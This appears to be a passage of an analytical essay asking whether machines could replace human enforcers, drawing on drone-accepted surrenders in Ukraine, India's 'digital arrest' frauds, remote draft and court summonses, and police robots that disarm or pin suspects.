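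Russia makes similar claims. In June 2026 the Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026) that a Russian drone had helped a trapped Ukrainian soldier reach Russian lines and surrender. This report deserves at least as much suspicion as the Ukrainian stories.

Still, the accounts come from many units over several years, and they agree on how the surrenders happened. This evidence is good enough to show that some soldiers under fire will disarm and walk into captivity on a machine's orders, but not to estimate what share would.

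### Why these men gave up

Drones alone rarely persuaded soldiers to surrender. In February 2025, nine Russian soldiers on the Pokrovsk front surrendered to a loudspeaker drone after the Ukrainian brigade operating it had spent several days destroying positions and wearing the infantry down, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Nine Russians surrender to drone with loudspeaker operated by Ukrainian paratroopers* (2025).

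The largest surrender of 2026 also suggests that hunger and isolation are much of the reason soldiers surrender. In Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counter-offensive near Lyman, the Third Army Corps says it captured more than 250 Russians and "eliminated" over 5,000, or about one captured for every 20 killed. As part of the operation, the corps attacked with armed ground robots dropped more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. But its chief of staff told NV, in *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), that his troops had encircled the Russian units first. Prisoners described eating bark and grass and drinking from puddles. The video shows dozens of them walking in single file through a forest under human guard. In *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) could not verify the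 video, but they note that Russian military bloggers complained about the failures of command and supply behind the surrenders.

The rates of one in 20 and one in 900 aren't directly comparable, because the winter figure counts only surrenders credited to drone units, while the Vivaldi figure counts all prisoners. Still, it is plausible that starving men who could reach human captors surrendered far more often than men whom drones found in the open.

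Some prisoners did not know they were surrendering to a machine. Near Huliaipole, in the south-east, a group of Russians heard a robot's machine gun close by and gave up. An officer of Ukraine's 131st Reconnaissance Battalion says in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* that they never thought to ask who was firing. Ukrainian soldiers right behind the robot captured them.

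Another officer of the same battalion, a robot platoon commander with the call sign "Viter", described what may be the same fight in an interview in 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026). Scouts were searching a village house by house when Russians fatally shot one of them. The scouts pulled back but stayed close enough to talk to the Russians, and the battalion attacked with bombers, FPV drones and the robot's machine gun for five to seven minutes. Four or five Russians then shouted that they wanted to surrender, loudly enough to be heard from far away. In this account the robot mattered because it brought a heavy machine gun that scouts on foot can't carry, while people did the negotiating and capturing.

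The machines' promises also came from people. One Ukrainian message, quoted in Ukrinform's *Drone carrying loudspeaker helps Ukrainian unit capture Russian soldier*, was "Surrender and you will live. Drop your weapons and follow the drone." A soldier has several reasons to believe it. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war, and Ukraine wants live prisoners because it can swap them for its own. Fedorov says openly that each prisoner is a chance to bring a Ukrainian home. Some drones also play evidence that the promise is kept. In February 2026 a Ukrainian brigade used a drone to broadcast an appeal recorded by two captured Russians, and three more men surrendered, according to hromadske's *Two Russian soldiers surrender, convince three others in Kharkiv Oblast*.

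These conditions strongly favour the captor. The soldier expects to die if he stays where he is, and if he surrenders he can expect to live and perhaps go home in a prisoner exchange. A dissident who gets a message telling her to report to a detention site is less certain to be punished if she refuses, and has less reason to think custody will be bearable.

Soldiers often have cause to doubt that surrender is safe, because their own side also has drones. The ministry mentions two Russians who were following a Ukrainian drone in February 2026 when a Russian drone struck them and killed one. In October 2026, a Ukrainian brigade said that a Russian drone had wounded a Russian soldier as he tried to surrender, and that the brigade had carried him off the field with a ground robot. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Rusové zaútočili na vlastního vojáka. Chtěl se vzdát*, nobody has independently verified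 the circumstances. Ukrainian officers also say that a growing number of Russian soldiers kill themselves under drone attack. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Soldiers Increasingly Take Own Lives Under Drone Swarms, Ukraine Says* (2026) reports that Fedorov blames propaganda that tells them to die rather than surrender. If the officers are right, some men faced with a drone refuse to surrender even when they see no way to survive.

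### Can a machine recognise surrender?

In these cases, a human pilot watching a screen also decided what it meant when men raised their hands. *Russian soldier took off his body armour, raised his hands* describes a man who raised his hands, bowed repeatedly, gestured at the drone and finally took off his armour. The operator then chose to spare him and led him to Ukrainian border guards.

A ruler trying to do without human enforcers would prefer software to make that choice, because pilots can refuse orders and need a working link to the machine. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt a radio link, and that a blast can cut a fibre-optic cable.

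The law of war forbids attacking anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It does not list which signs count as surrender. Raised hands and a dropped weapon usually do, but a white flag traditionally means only that someone wants to talk. Lawyers also disagree about whether a surrender counts when the other side has no practical way of accepting it. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter radioed that two insurgents had got out of a truck and wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they "cannot surrender to aircraft", and the crew killed them both. Jasutis and colleagues agree with a critic who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". If the advice were right, nobody could surrender to a drone either, so people would have no reason to stop running from one.

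*Twenty Seconds to Comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), was the first detailed treatment of surrender to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow grants for the sake of argument that such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians. He suggests they could find a soldier by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. Recognising surrender is harder because the machine has to detect what the soldier is doing, including whether he has dropped the gun and left cover.

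The machine also has to work out what the soldier means by his signal. Signals vary between countries and between kinds of unit, so Sparrow argues that recognising surrender is a matter of recognising intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, intend to signal this, and intend the signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent. Because some soldiers fake surrender, the machine must also judge whether he is sincere.

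Sparrow thought that recognising surrender would remain difficult for machines for perhaps several decades. Robots already on the front line can detect and track people, so his point about perception has become dated sooner than that. Later writers have been more hopeful. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) counts recognising basic signs of surrender among problems that are difficult at worst and "not impossible", but its worked example is spotting a red cross on a tent, which is much easier than judging whether a man with his hands up is really surrendering. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that weapons should identify surrendering, wounded or unarmed people from ordinary and infrared images, so that the burden falls on the attacker. The dispute was still open in December 2025, when *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025)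 described the critics' core objection as being that these weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

Part of the disagreement is about how good a machine has to be. Sparrow distinguishes between doing as well as human soldiers actually do, doing as well as we could reasonably expect of them, and almost never making a mistake. The first standard is low, as the Apache case shows. Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* centres on the comparison with human soldiers. Anyone who wants to reduce deaths should accept a machine that does better than the average soldier, but someone who thinks that each surrendering person has a right not to be attacked may want a higher standard.

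One way around the problem is for a human to approve every attack, as Ukrainian pilots in effect do, but then the weapon is useless when the link fails. Another is for soldiers to carry electronic beacons that signal surrender. Sparrow finds it implausible that insurgents would have them, but a ruler has an easier task than an army, because most of his subjects already carry a phone. However, a beacon solves the problem only if the machine ignores every other signal, and then someone with a flat battery could not surrender.

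*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), which predates Sparrow's article, offers a more promising idea. Under one of its rules for an autonomous weapon, if a target complies with a demand to surrender, the weapon keeps tracking him but does not attack. The weapon then has to check whether a person has done what he was told, which a camera can often show, instead of interpreting his gestures. The rule also fits the law reasonably well, since Jasutis and colleagues describe surrender as a continuing obligation to obey the captor's reasonable demands. But checking compliance doesn't reveal a grenade under a coat, and the rule ties up a drone for as long as the person needs watching.

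Sparrow notes in a footnote that a machine that can't take anyone into custody is easy to fool. Troops can raise their hands when it arrives and pick up their rifles when it leaves. If no human unit is near enough to collect them, Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Armies that expected this might treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be disastrous. So a machine that accepts surrender too easily weakens the threat, because people can escape it with a gesture.

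A machine that fails to recognize surrenders weakens the threat in the opposite way, because people can't count on being spared if they comply. How much this matters depends on how bad it would be to refuse. By the compliance rule above, a soldier who rates the harm of refusing at 90 and of custody at 30 should come out unless the machine shoots more than six in seven of those who surrender. Someone with a good hiding place, who rates the harm of refusing at 40, should stay hidden if it shoots more than one in seven. Men trapped in a dugout may therefore surrender even to an unreliable machine, but people with somewhere else to go will not, and most of the people a ruler polices in a city would have somewhere else to go.

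Sparrow worries most about weapons on what he calls a "long leash", which roam for hours and attack targets that no person has looked at. He thinks using them could come close to an order to take no prisoners, even if nobody intends it, because soldiers who want to surrender may have no way to. Soldiers who believed that would have no reason to put up their hands. To persuade soldiers that they can surrender safely, Ukraine broadcasts appeals from captives and publishes films of men who followed a drone and lived. One film of a drone killing a man with his hands up would make those appeals less convincing, whether a pilot or a software error was to blame.

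## Do civilians report when ordered from a distance?

The soldiers who followed drones into captivity had mostly been under attack beforehand. Civilians more often receive orders by letter or phone, when they are not under attack. Governments routinely send such orders, telling people to come to court, join the army or leave the country, and officers can go after those who ignore them. But in some of the most striking cases, people obeyed criminals in India who had no power to arrest anyone.

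### Arrest by video call

On 3 September 2025, fraudsters began a "digital arrest" of Shashi and Harish Sachdeva, a retired couple in Ambala, in the northern Indian state of Haryana. Indians use the term for a fraud in which fake police hold people by video call until they pay. The callers posed as police and as officers of the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's main federal investigative agency, and told the couple they were suspects in a huge money-laundering case.

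Jain (2025), in *The Digital Arrest Scam That Made India's Supreme Court Take Note*, reports that the callers watched the Sachdevas, a couple, through Skype, forbade them to talk to anyone and made them ask permission even to use the bathroom. When Harish went to a neighbour's house for a friend's prayer service, the callers timed him to the second. He said they also knew when he went to buy milk and which rickshaw driver he had spoken to. The callers threatened the couple's granddaughter.

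By 16 September the couple had cashed in their gold and sent the callers ₹10.55 million (about $120,000). The fraudsters then messaged the couple's daughter, who helped her parents switch off the phone. The couple believe the fraudsters contacted her because they had decided there was nothing left to take.

The couple wrote to the Supreme Court of India. *In Re* (2025), the order that opened a case on the court's own initiative, lists the documents that the fraudsters had forged, including an arrest order, an order freezing assets and a surveillance order with judges' signatures. The Ambala police had already registered the complaint under several sections of the criminal code, including one on wrongful confinement. Nobody had locked the Sachdevas in, but they did not know that they could leave at any time.

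Other victims stayed under control for much longer. The Free Press Journal describes three cases that the CBI is investigating:

- A professor reported her daily movements to the callers for more than three months from October 2023, and paid them ₹76.7 million in 42 transactions.
- A doctor in Gujarat stayed in constant video contact from 15 March to 25 June and shared her live location when she travelled. She transferred ₹192.4 million to about 30 accounts.
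- An 81-year-old businessman lost ₹154.5 million over six weeks in early 2026, isolated in his room for days at a time, until his son visited for a festival.

The fraudsters could also make people go where they were told. Shweta Arya was at work in Gurgaon, near Delhi, when she got her call. She told Jain that she recognised it as a scam at first, but stayed on the line to see where it would lead. The callers got her to go home and install Skype, and she stayed online for eight days. She said she was so frightened that she "would've probably committed murder if they had asked me to". The callers had also taken over her phone, and she could not end the call until a friend got through and told her how.

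All three cases whose endings are known in any detail ended with an outsider involved, a daughter in one, a son in another and a friend in the third. Isolation therefore did much to keep the victims confined. The cyberpsychologist Nirali Bhatia makes the same point to Jain, saying that being cut off from other people magnifies the fear and removes any chance of checking the story.

Threatening people into staying home is easier, in Schelling's scheme, than threatening them into acting, but the fraudsters also compelled their victims to sell shares, take out loans and make dozens of bank transfers.

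### A borrowed threat

Digital arrest has no basis in Indian law. Nyaaya's *Digital Arrest* (2026), a legal guide for the public, says that real officers never arrest or interrogate anyone over a video call. The callers could not carry out their threat, so it worked because of what people thought the real police could do to them.

Scroll.in's *Feels like I was under hypnosis* (2024) quotes experts who say that most Indians fear getting involved with the law even when they know they are innocent. The cyber security expert Srinivas Kodali said that Indians see the police as corrupt, so when an officer on a screen asks for a bribe, they pay it. On this account, fraudsters who impersonate the police are more threatening where the police have a bad reputation than where people trust them.

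Some victims feared public disgrace most. A woman whom The Quint calls Sushma comes from a distinguished family, and feared that an arrest would ruin its reputation and her daughter's career. The callers told her they could make the problem go away. She stayed on calls for nearly two months, hid them from her family and her company's investors, and lost ₹60 million. By the compliance rule, the callers' offer was close to ideal, because she could seemingly avoid being handcuffed in front of her neighbours by spending a few weeks at home and handing over money that she would supposedly get back.

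A ruler without human enforcers could not rely on this threat indefinitely, because the victims expected people in uniform to come to the door. The memory of his old police force could probably keep people afraid for a while, but after that he would have to give them another reason to be afraid.

He would have two advantages over the fraudsters. Because the threat would come from a real government, a victim's relatives would confirm that the danger was real and many would beg the victim to comply, whereas the fraudsters' story collapses as soon as a victim talks to a sensible relative. He also would not have to keep each victim on a call for weeks.

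### Counting only those who believed

Indian officials have published the number of complaints and the sums lost. Rajya Sabha (2025), a government answer to the upper house of India's parliament, has the figures for the first three years below. Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026) gives the later totals from a government report to the Supreme Court. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) has the exact count for 2026. A crore is 10 million rupees.

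| Year | Complaints | Losses (₹ crore) | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 91 | ₹23,000 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 339 | ₹56,000 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 1,936 | ₹157,000 |
| 2025 | 58,239 | 1,211 | ₹208,000 |
| 2026, January to August | 21,928 | 647 | ₹295,000 |

By the end of 2025, the Supreme Court had heard the best-known figure for digital arrest scams, almost ₹3,000 crore (about $335 million), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Apex Court Hands CBI Nationwide Probe of $335 Million Digital Arrest Scams*. It only makes sense as a total for several years, since no single year's figure comes near it.

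The official category is "digital arrest scams and related cyber crimes", so some of these people did not spend days in front of a camera. But many victims never report the crime. NDTV's *Inside India's Scariest Scam and How to Stop It* cites a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a nonprofit, in which only 28 percent of financial scam victims told law enforcement.

The larger gap in the data is the people who hung up. They lost nothing and had little reason to complain, so nobody knows how many calls the fraudsters made. If it took a million calls to produce the complaints of 2024, about one person in eight obeyed. If it took ten million, about one in 80 did. Fraudsters could get rich at either rate, but a ruler could not govern if only one person in 80 reported when ordered.

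Several Indian states told the Supreme Court that the victims of digital arrest scams are most often senior citizens. The Tribune's *Supreme Court flags rise in digital arrest scams* reports that one victim, a 78-year-old retired banker, lost almost ₹23 crore in about a month, and quotes the court calling it "shocking" that well-educated people fall for this. It is less surprising if educated people with careers and fixed deposits have more to lose from an arrest. But fraudsters also choose to call people with savings, so the list of victims can't show that such people are more obedient than anyone else.

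Complaints fell by more than half in 2025 and kept falling in 2026, while the average loss rose. People may have learned that the threat was empty. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, had warned about digital arrest in his radio programme in October 2024, and banks were sending regular warnings. As the easier targets stopped believing the threat, the fraudsters may have concentrated on a few rich people.

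In December 2025 the Supreme Court of India put the CBI in charge of digital arrest cases across the country, let it investigate bankers who had helped open accounts for the stolen money, and told it to seek Interpol's help because many callers work from abroad. In February 2026 the court noted that the CBI would take cases with losses of at least ₹10 crore, and asked regulators to devise a scheme to compensate victims. The court's order of 4 August 2026 gave the central bank four weeks to circulate a procedure for dealing with suspicious accounts, according to The Hitavada's *SC issues directions against cyber scams*.

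Nearly all of these measures concern bank accounts, SIM cards and refunds. Victims were usually held in their own homes, so the police had nowhere to raid and the authorities went after the payments. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall in complaints came from people losing their fear.

### Summoned to the army

Russia has come closer than most states to automatically enforcing an order to report. When it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, several hundred thousand people left the country. A law of April 2023 was designed to make leaving harder. It created an electronic register of draft summonses. A summons counts as delivered seven days after it appears there, whether or not the man has seen it. A man who has been summoned may not leave the country. If he has not reported within 20 days of the date in the summons, he also may not drive, register a car or a home,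 or take out a loan. The restrictions end when he reports.

All of this can happen without an officer finding him. It is punishment in place, used to compel him, and like other punishment of this kind it has little effect on a man who doesn't drive, travel or borrow.

Russia has therefore kept using human enforcers. Police in Moscow have picked up men at metro stations after face-recognition cameras flagged them, and have raided hostels and gyms for men who owed military service. Police officers still take the men to the enlistment office. Part of the reason may be that the register is new, since the government introduced it gradually, beginning with pilots in three regions in 2024.

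The government also uses the summons mainly to draft young men for a year's service, and says it does not send these conscripts to fight in Ukraine. It relies mostly on volunteers for the fighting and pays them well. In July 2024 the city of Moscow began offering a signing bonus of 1.9 million roubles, then about $22,000. The state would not need to pay so much if it trusted the electronic summons to bring in enough soldiers for the war.

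Ukraine demands more, since a man it mobilises may be sent to the front and his service has no fixed end. Under a law that took effect in May 2024, men of military age had 60 days to update their details with the authorities, which they could do on a phone app called Reserve+. According to the defence ministry, about 4.7 million people updated their details by the deadline. This is a large response to an order from a distance, but the order required only an address and a phone number.

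Far fewer men have been willing to take the next step. In January 2026 Fedorov, the defence minister, told parliament that about two million Ukrainians were wanted for evading mobilisation and that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Recruitment officers, often with police, stop men in the street to check their papers and take some of them away on the spot in minibuses, a practice Ukrainians call "busification". Videos of officers dragging men into the minibuses have caused much anger, and the government would surely have relied on an app instead if that had been enough.

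The two responses differ roughly as expected from the compliance rule. A man who fails to report in Ukraine risks a fine, the loss of his driving licence and, if a court convicts him of evasion, up to five years in prison. Many men evidently think fighting in a trench is worse. Ukraine could raise the penalty, but to change their minds it would have to threaten something about as bad as the war.

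Neither case gives a reliable rate of obedience. The two million include men who moved house and never told anyone, and some of those who did report expected an officer to come for them if they didn't. Officers back up the remote order in both countries, so it is hard to know how many people would report if the order were all they faced.

### Calling fugitives home

China has tried to bring back people who live abroad, where its police cannot lawfully arrest them. Operation Fox Hunt, which began in 2014, pursues suspects in corruption and other economic crimes. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Spain, reported in *Involuntary Returns* (2022) that, by official Chinese figures, almost 10,000 people had come back since 2014. Few had been extradited. The group found that Chinese officials mostly relied on "persuasion", which could mean questioning or detaining relatives in China,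 sending agents to visit the target abroad, or, in a small number of cases, kidnapping.

*110 Overseas*, which Safeguard Defenders published later the same year, cites a much larger number. Chinese police announced that they had persuaded 230,000 people suspected of telephone and online fraud to return between April 2021 and July 2022. Local notices threatened to keep suspects' children out of good schools and to restrict their relatives in other ways.

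Beijing says instead that it is recovering criminals, that its officers respect other countries' laws and sovereignty, and that the overseas "service stations" Safeguard Defenders linked to the campaign were run by volunteers who helped Chinese citizens with paperwork such as driving licences. The 230,000 probably include many people who had gone to work in fraud compounds in South-East Asia, some of whom may have been glad to leave. The number is a police force's claim about its own success, and it doesn't show how many people would have stayed away without the pressure.

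These methods show that a ruler can put pressure on someone abroad through relatives who can still be detained. This pressure can fail, as it did in a New Jersey case. Agents working for China flew a former official's elderly father to the United States to persuade the official to return, and in 2018 two men left a note at the official's house. It said that if he went back and served ten years in prison, "your wife and children will be all right". Despite this explicit assurance, he did not go, and in 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over the campaign against him.

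Perhaps he thought ten years was too long, or did not believe the note. He also had a government that would protect him, which a person inside China lacks. Pressuring his relatives took a lot of human work, because somebody had to visit the family, escort the father and deliver the note. A ruler could instead send the threats by phone and cut off the relatives' bank accounts by computer, but detaining a relative raises the same custody problem again.

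### Told to leave

In March 2025 the Trump administration turned an existing border app into CBP Home, which lets people who are in the United States illegally declare that they intend to leave. From May the government offered them a free flight and $1,000, and in January 2026 it raised the payment to $2,600. It also offered to forgive certain fines and said people who signed up would be a lower priority for arrest. The administration paired its threat with a promise, as Schelling would have advised. Immigration lawyers warned the promise was not binding, and that leaving could bar some people from returning for up to ten years.

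In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security said that 1.9 million people had "self-deported" since January and that it had deported more than 600,000. The first number is seriously disputed. It rests on estimates of how much the immigrant population had shrunk, which draw on a government household survey. Immigrants who fear arrest may refuse to answer or may hide where they were born. Population estimates also can't show why people left, and undocumented immigrants were going home every year before the app existed. The department credited the app with only tens of thousands of departures.

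If fear did drive many people out, it was fear of officers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was holding close to 70,000 people at the end of 2025, up from about 39,000 when Trump took office, and Congress had given it money for 10,000 more officers. The government advertised the arrests heavily, partly to make leaving look like the better choice. So the American figures, even read optimistically, are evidence about an app backed by a large police force.

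An order to leave the country is also easier to obey than an order to report to prison. The person chooses when to leave, keeps their savings and ends up free, though often far from their family. A ruler who only wants his opponents out of the country is more likely to succeed from a distance than one who wants them in prison.

### Court dates and prison gates

Ordinary courts provide the best base rates, because judges order large numbers of people to return on a given day and clerks record who does. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed people charged with felonies in the country's 75 largest counties in 2009. Of those released before trial, about 17 percent missed a court date, and 3 percent were still missing after a year. Most came despite facing serious charges, but judges had chosen whom to release, many defendants had money at stake as bail, and the police looked for at least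 some of those who didn't come.

People accused of trivial offences can be less likely to report. In New York City, about 40 percent of those who got a summons for something like drinking in public or riding a bicycle on the pavement used to miss their hearing, which could lead to an arrest warrant. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested whether people were overlooking or forgetting their hearings. They redesigned the summons form to make the date and place easy to see, which cut missed hearings by 13 percent. In a second study, text-message reminders cut them by 21 percent.

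So some of what looks like defiance is forgetfulness, or is caused by a badly designed form. This helps a ruler who gives orders remotely, because reminders are cheap to send. It also makes his threats harder to use, because he can't easily tell a rebel from someone who lost the letter. If he sends a drone after both, he teaches people that harmless mistakes are as dangerous for them as defiance.

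Some people report to prison on their own. Federal judges in the United States often let a convicted defendant go home after sentencing and report to the prison on a set date. The prison service treats this as a sign of reliability and counts it towards a place in a lower-security prison. The Netherlands sends some convicted people a letter telling them when and where to report. When they arrive, the only physical work left for staff is to search them and close the door.

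Self-surrender to prison is the nearest thing in ordinary life to custody without an arrest, and it works because of whom the courts select. These people have usually attended every hearing, and they have a fixed address and often a family. Their sentences have an end date, and running would add years. They also trust the prison to release them on time. Courts do not use self-surrender for people facing life for murder.

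### Who reports

People who obey an order from a distance tend to have something that the person giving the order can reach, such as savings, a licence, a reputation or a child at school. They also expect to keep most of it if they obey. The Indian victims met both conditions, or believed they did. Most defendants on bail and Dutch convicts summoned by letter also meet them.

Those who stay away expect something much worse, such as the front line or decades in prison, or have little that a ruler can take away. Others have somewhere to go, like the former official in New Jersey. A person who already lives in hiding, pays cash and has no dependants is almost immune to a summons, and a committed opponent can start living more like this once the first threats arrive. But a fugitive organiser can't easily keep a job or hold public meetings, and a ruler might be satisfied with that.

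The earlier example, in which 950 out of 1,000 people reported, probably assumed too much compliance. If people reported at the same rate as defendants in the American felony courts, 170 would miss the date and 30 would still be missing a year later. In those courts, police brought in some of the defendants who returned within the year.

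## What machines can do when a person refuses

A summons works only if the person obeys it. Some people who fail to report are defying the order, but others are asleep, drunk, badly hurt or too confused to follow it, and threats don't work on people who can't act on them. Still others only pretend to comply. Police officers deal with all of them in much the same way, by taking hold of them. A captor that can't do this has to wait, hurt them or kill them.

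Few people fight the police. William Bozeman and colleagues found in *Injuries Associated with Police Use of Force* (2018) that officers in three American police agencies used force in about one in 128 arrests. A ruler without officers couldn't expect a rate that low. Many of the people arrested without force presumably gave in because an officer was there and could grab them.

Machines improve waiting more than any other option. In 1996 the FBI waited 81 days for the Montana Freemen, an armed anti-government group, to leave their ranch, and the group surrendered without a shot. Hundreds of agents took turns at that siege. Cameras and drones could do most of the watching with a much smaller staff, and the people inside would still run out of food. But a ruler would need a siege for every person who refused, and waiting would leave an unconscious man to die.

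Pain doesn't reliably bring people out either. At Waco, Texas, in 1993, the FBI pumped tear gas into the building of the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, after a 51-day siege. A fire broke out, and only nine people inside escaped. Killing is the easiest of the three for a machine. In July 2016, Dallas police ended a stand-off by sending in a robot with a bomb, killing a gunman who had shot five officers dead.

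### Three arrests that machines nearly made

Two months after Dallas, sheriff's deputies in the desert north of Los Angeles used a similar robot to take a man alive. They had chased Ray Bunge, an attempted murder suspect, into a dark field, where he hid in a hollow behind shrubs and fence wire. A helicopter crew found him and saw he had a gun. According to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Lancaster Gunman Disarmed by LASD Special Weapons Team Robot* (2016), he refused to surrender for more than six hours.

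Officers then drove armoured vehicles up in front of Bunge and shouted orders over loudspeakers, while others steered the robot in from behind. He was lying on his stomach with the gun next to his feet. The robot picked it up without his noticing, carried it to the officers, came back and pulled away the fence wire. He looked up, realised that he had lost his gun and his cover, and surrendered.

Gizmodo's *Police Robot Grabs Gun From Suspect in LA, Ending Standoff* describes the weapon as a shotgun, while Pearl, writing for VICE, describes it as a rifle. The tactic worked because the gun was on the ground. The robot never touched Bunge, but taking the gun removed his reason for holding out, and he then surrendered to armed officers.

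A robot in Lubbock, Texas, used its weight on a man. In September 2024, officers went to a hotel to arrest Felix Delarosa, a parolee who had tampered with his electronic monitoring device. Such a device confines someone without guards only until he breaks it, and then somebody has to find him. Blaze Media's *High-tech hero*, which draws partly on local station KCBD, says that he fired at the officers and that a police sniper allegedly hit him.

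The bomb squad then sent its robot to the broken window of his room. Delarosa threw a sheet over it and shot at it. The operator shook the sheet off the robot and sprayed tear gas into the room. After several minutes Delarosa crawled out through the window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him, "pinning him to the ground", according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. Officers from a SWAT team, which handles dangerous arrests, then took him to an ambulance, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*.

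This is probably the closest that any police robot has come to seizing a resisting adult. But the man had apparently been shot, could hardly see because of the gas, and had already left the room on his own. Parking a heavy robot on someone can also easily kill him. Officers sometimes kill people by pinning them down, even though they can feel a person go limp. The Associated Press counted more than 1,000 people who died between 2012 and 2021 after American police used force that is not supposed to be lethal, such as holding them face down.

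The third case drew the most excitement, though it deserves the least. On 18 June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house where Austin Carter, a wanted parolee, was hiding. He didn't answer negotiators. A small drone found him motionless in a corner of the garage, with a knife in one hand and the other hand under his body. The deputies attached a strong magnet to a drone, which the pilot used to pull the knife away. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), the drone was a $999 consumer model that weighs less than 400 grams.

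The deputies said that Carter seemed to be either playing dead or lying in wait, CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* reports. Bindman, in SFGate, described him as apparently unconscious, and NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) says that the flight established he had an "altered level of consciousness". In *Robot Police Officers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the drone a small step towards robot police officers. Several of his readers, who had watched the video, replied that Carter had not tightened his grip, and that the magnet would have failed if he had.

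A robot dog then cleared debris from the garage, and a police dog seized Carter, who needed treatment for a minor bite. Police have used dogs to seize people for over a century. Dogs can catch and hold a running man, and they never refuse an order on principle, but they need a handler to send them in, call them off and handcuff the suspect.

Officers also had to finish a simpler job in Round Rock, Texas. They sent a robot into a house to look for explosives, and it found a man who did not respond. He was not resisting, but the robot could not pick him up. The City of Round Rock's *Police respond to barricaded subject* describes officers going in, checking that he was alive and taking him to hospital.

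In all of these cases, the machines reduced the danger to people more than they reduced the work. That would still help a ruler who keeps a few human enforcers, because the enforcers would not have to be as brave.

### Gas, nets and shocks

Police forces have used tear gas drones far more often than robots that touch people. Israel seems to have been the first country to use them widely, against the Gaza border protests of 2018, according to Bellingcat's *First ISIS, then Iraq, now Israel* (2018). The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations & Physicians for Human Rights report that a UN commission found one drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. In February 2024, police in the state of Haryana became the first Indian force to use tear gas drones, against farmers marching on Delhi. Police sources cited in Amnesty International's *India* (2024) said officers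 had used at least 4,500 tear gas grenades in six hours, some of them from drones.

Gas can clear a street, but it doesn't capture people, because they can run in any direction. It works better for capture when there is only one way out. In Levelland, Texas, in 2021, after a shoot-out that killed a SWAT sergeant, police used robots and gas to force a gunman out of the bathroom where he was hiding (KTTZ, 2021). Officers had surrounded the house, and without them he could have kept going after he came out.

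A net should be more useful, since it stops the person where he is. The Chinese company Logon Technology makes a spherical police robot, the RT-G, that carries net guns, tear gas and loudspeakers. Futurism reports that it weighs about 125 kilograms and can reach 35 kilometres an hour. Global Times' *Chinese researchers develop amphibious spherical robot assisting in police patrol* (2024) says it can "track, combat and capture". It has patrolled in the city of Wenzhou alongside police officers, in what heise online's *Fighting crime* describes as a trial. No report describes it catching a suspect. If it caught one, someone would still have to untangle him, empty his pockets and carry him away.

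Electric shocks have the same problem, with less time to solve it. A standard Taser shock lasts about five seconds, during which officers are supposed to handcuff the person. A drone could deliver the shock but not handcuff the person. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced plans in 2022 for a Taser drone to stop school shootings, but paused them after a backlash.

Another American company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned to start school trials in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. Its drones are meant to distract an attacker, crash into him and spray him with an irritant. EFF, a digital rights group that opposes armed police drones, points out that online demonstrations show the drones hitting stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. Real suspects can fight back, and one in Sacramento County shot down a sheriff's drone before deputies detained him, according to CBS News' *Suspect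 barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*. The company wants to stop a gunman until police can arrive, so its drones might be useful even if they can never arrest anyone.

### Carrying someone away

Once a person has stopped moving, or is willing to ride, transport looks like the easiest step to automate. Ukrainian ground robots already carry most of some brigades' supplies to the front, and one brigade used them to move more than 200 tonnes in a month. But an officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions four robots in five never arrive, because of rough ground and Russian drones. Driving on city streets in peacetime would be much easier.

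These vehicles also carry wounded soldiers. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion described recovering a man who had spent 33 days wounded behind Russian lines. Six attempts had failed. On the seventh, a remotely operated wheeled robot called MAUL brought him out in an armoured capsule. It drove 64 kilometres in almost six hours, more than half of it on a damaged wheel.

MAUL has no arms, so the casualty has to climb in or be lifted in by someone else, as with the flatbed robots. In the 2000s the American company Vecna tried to fill that gap with BEAR, a tracked robot with hydraulic arms that was meant to pick up a wounded soldier and carry him to safety. It could lift more than 200 kilograms, but the US Army never put it into service. Engineers have long been able to build a machine that picks up a limp body, but armies still mostly leave the job to soldiers, perhaps because they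 found the machines too slow or too risky for the casualty. A ruler who didn't care about hurting the person could accept a cruder machine.

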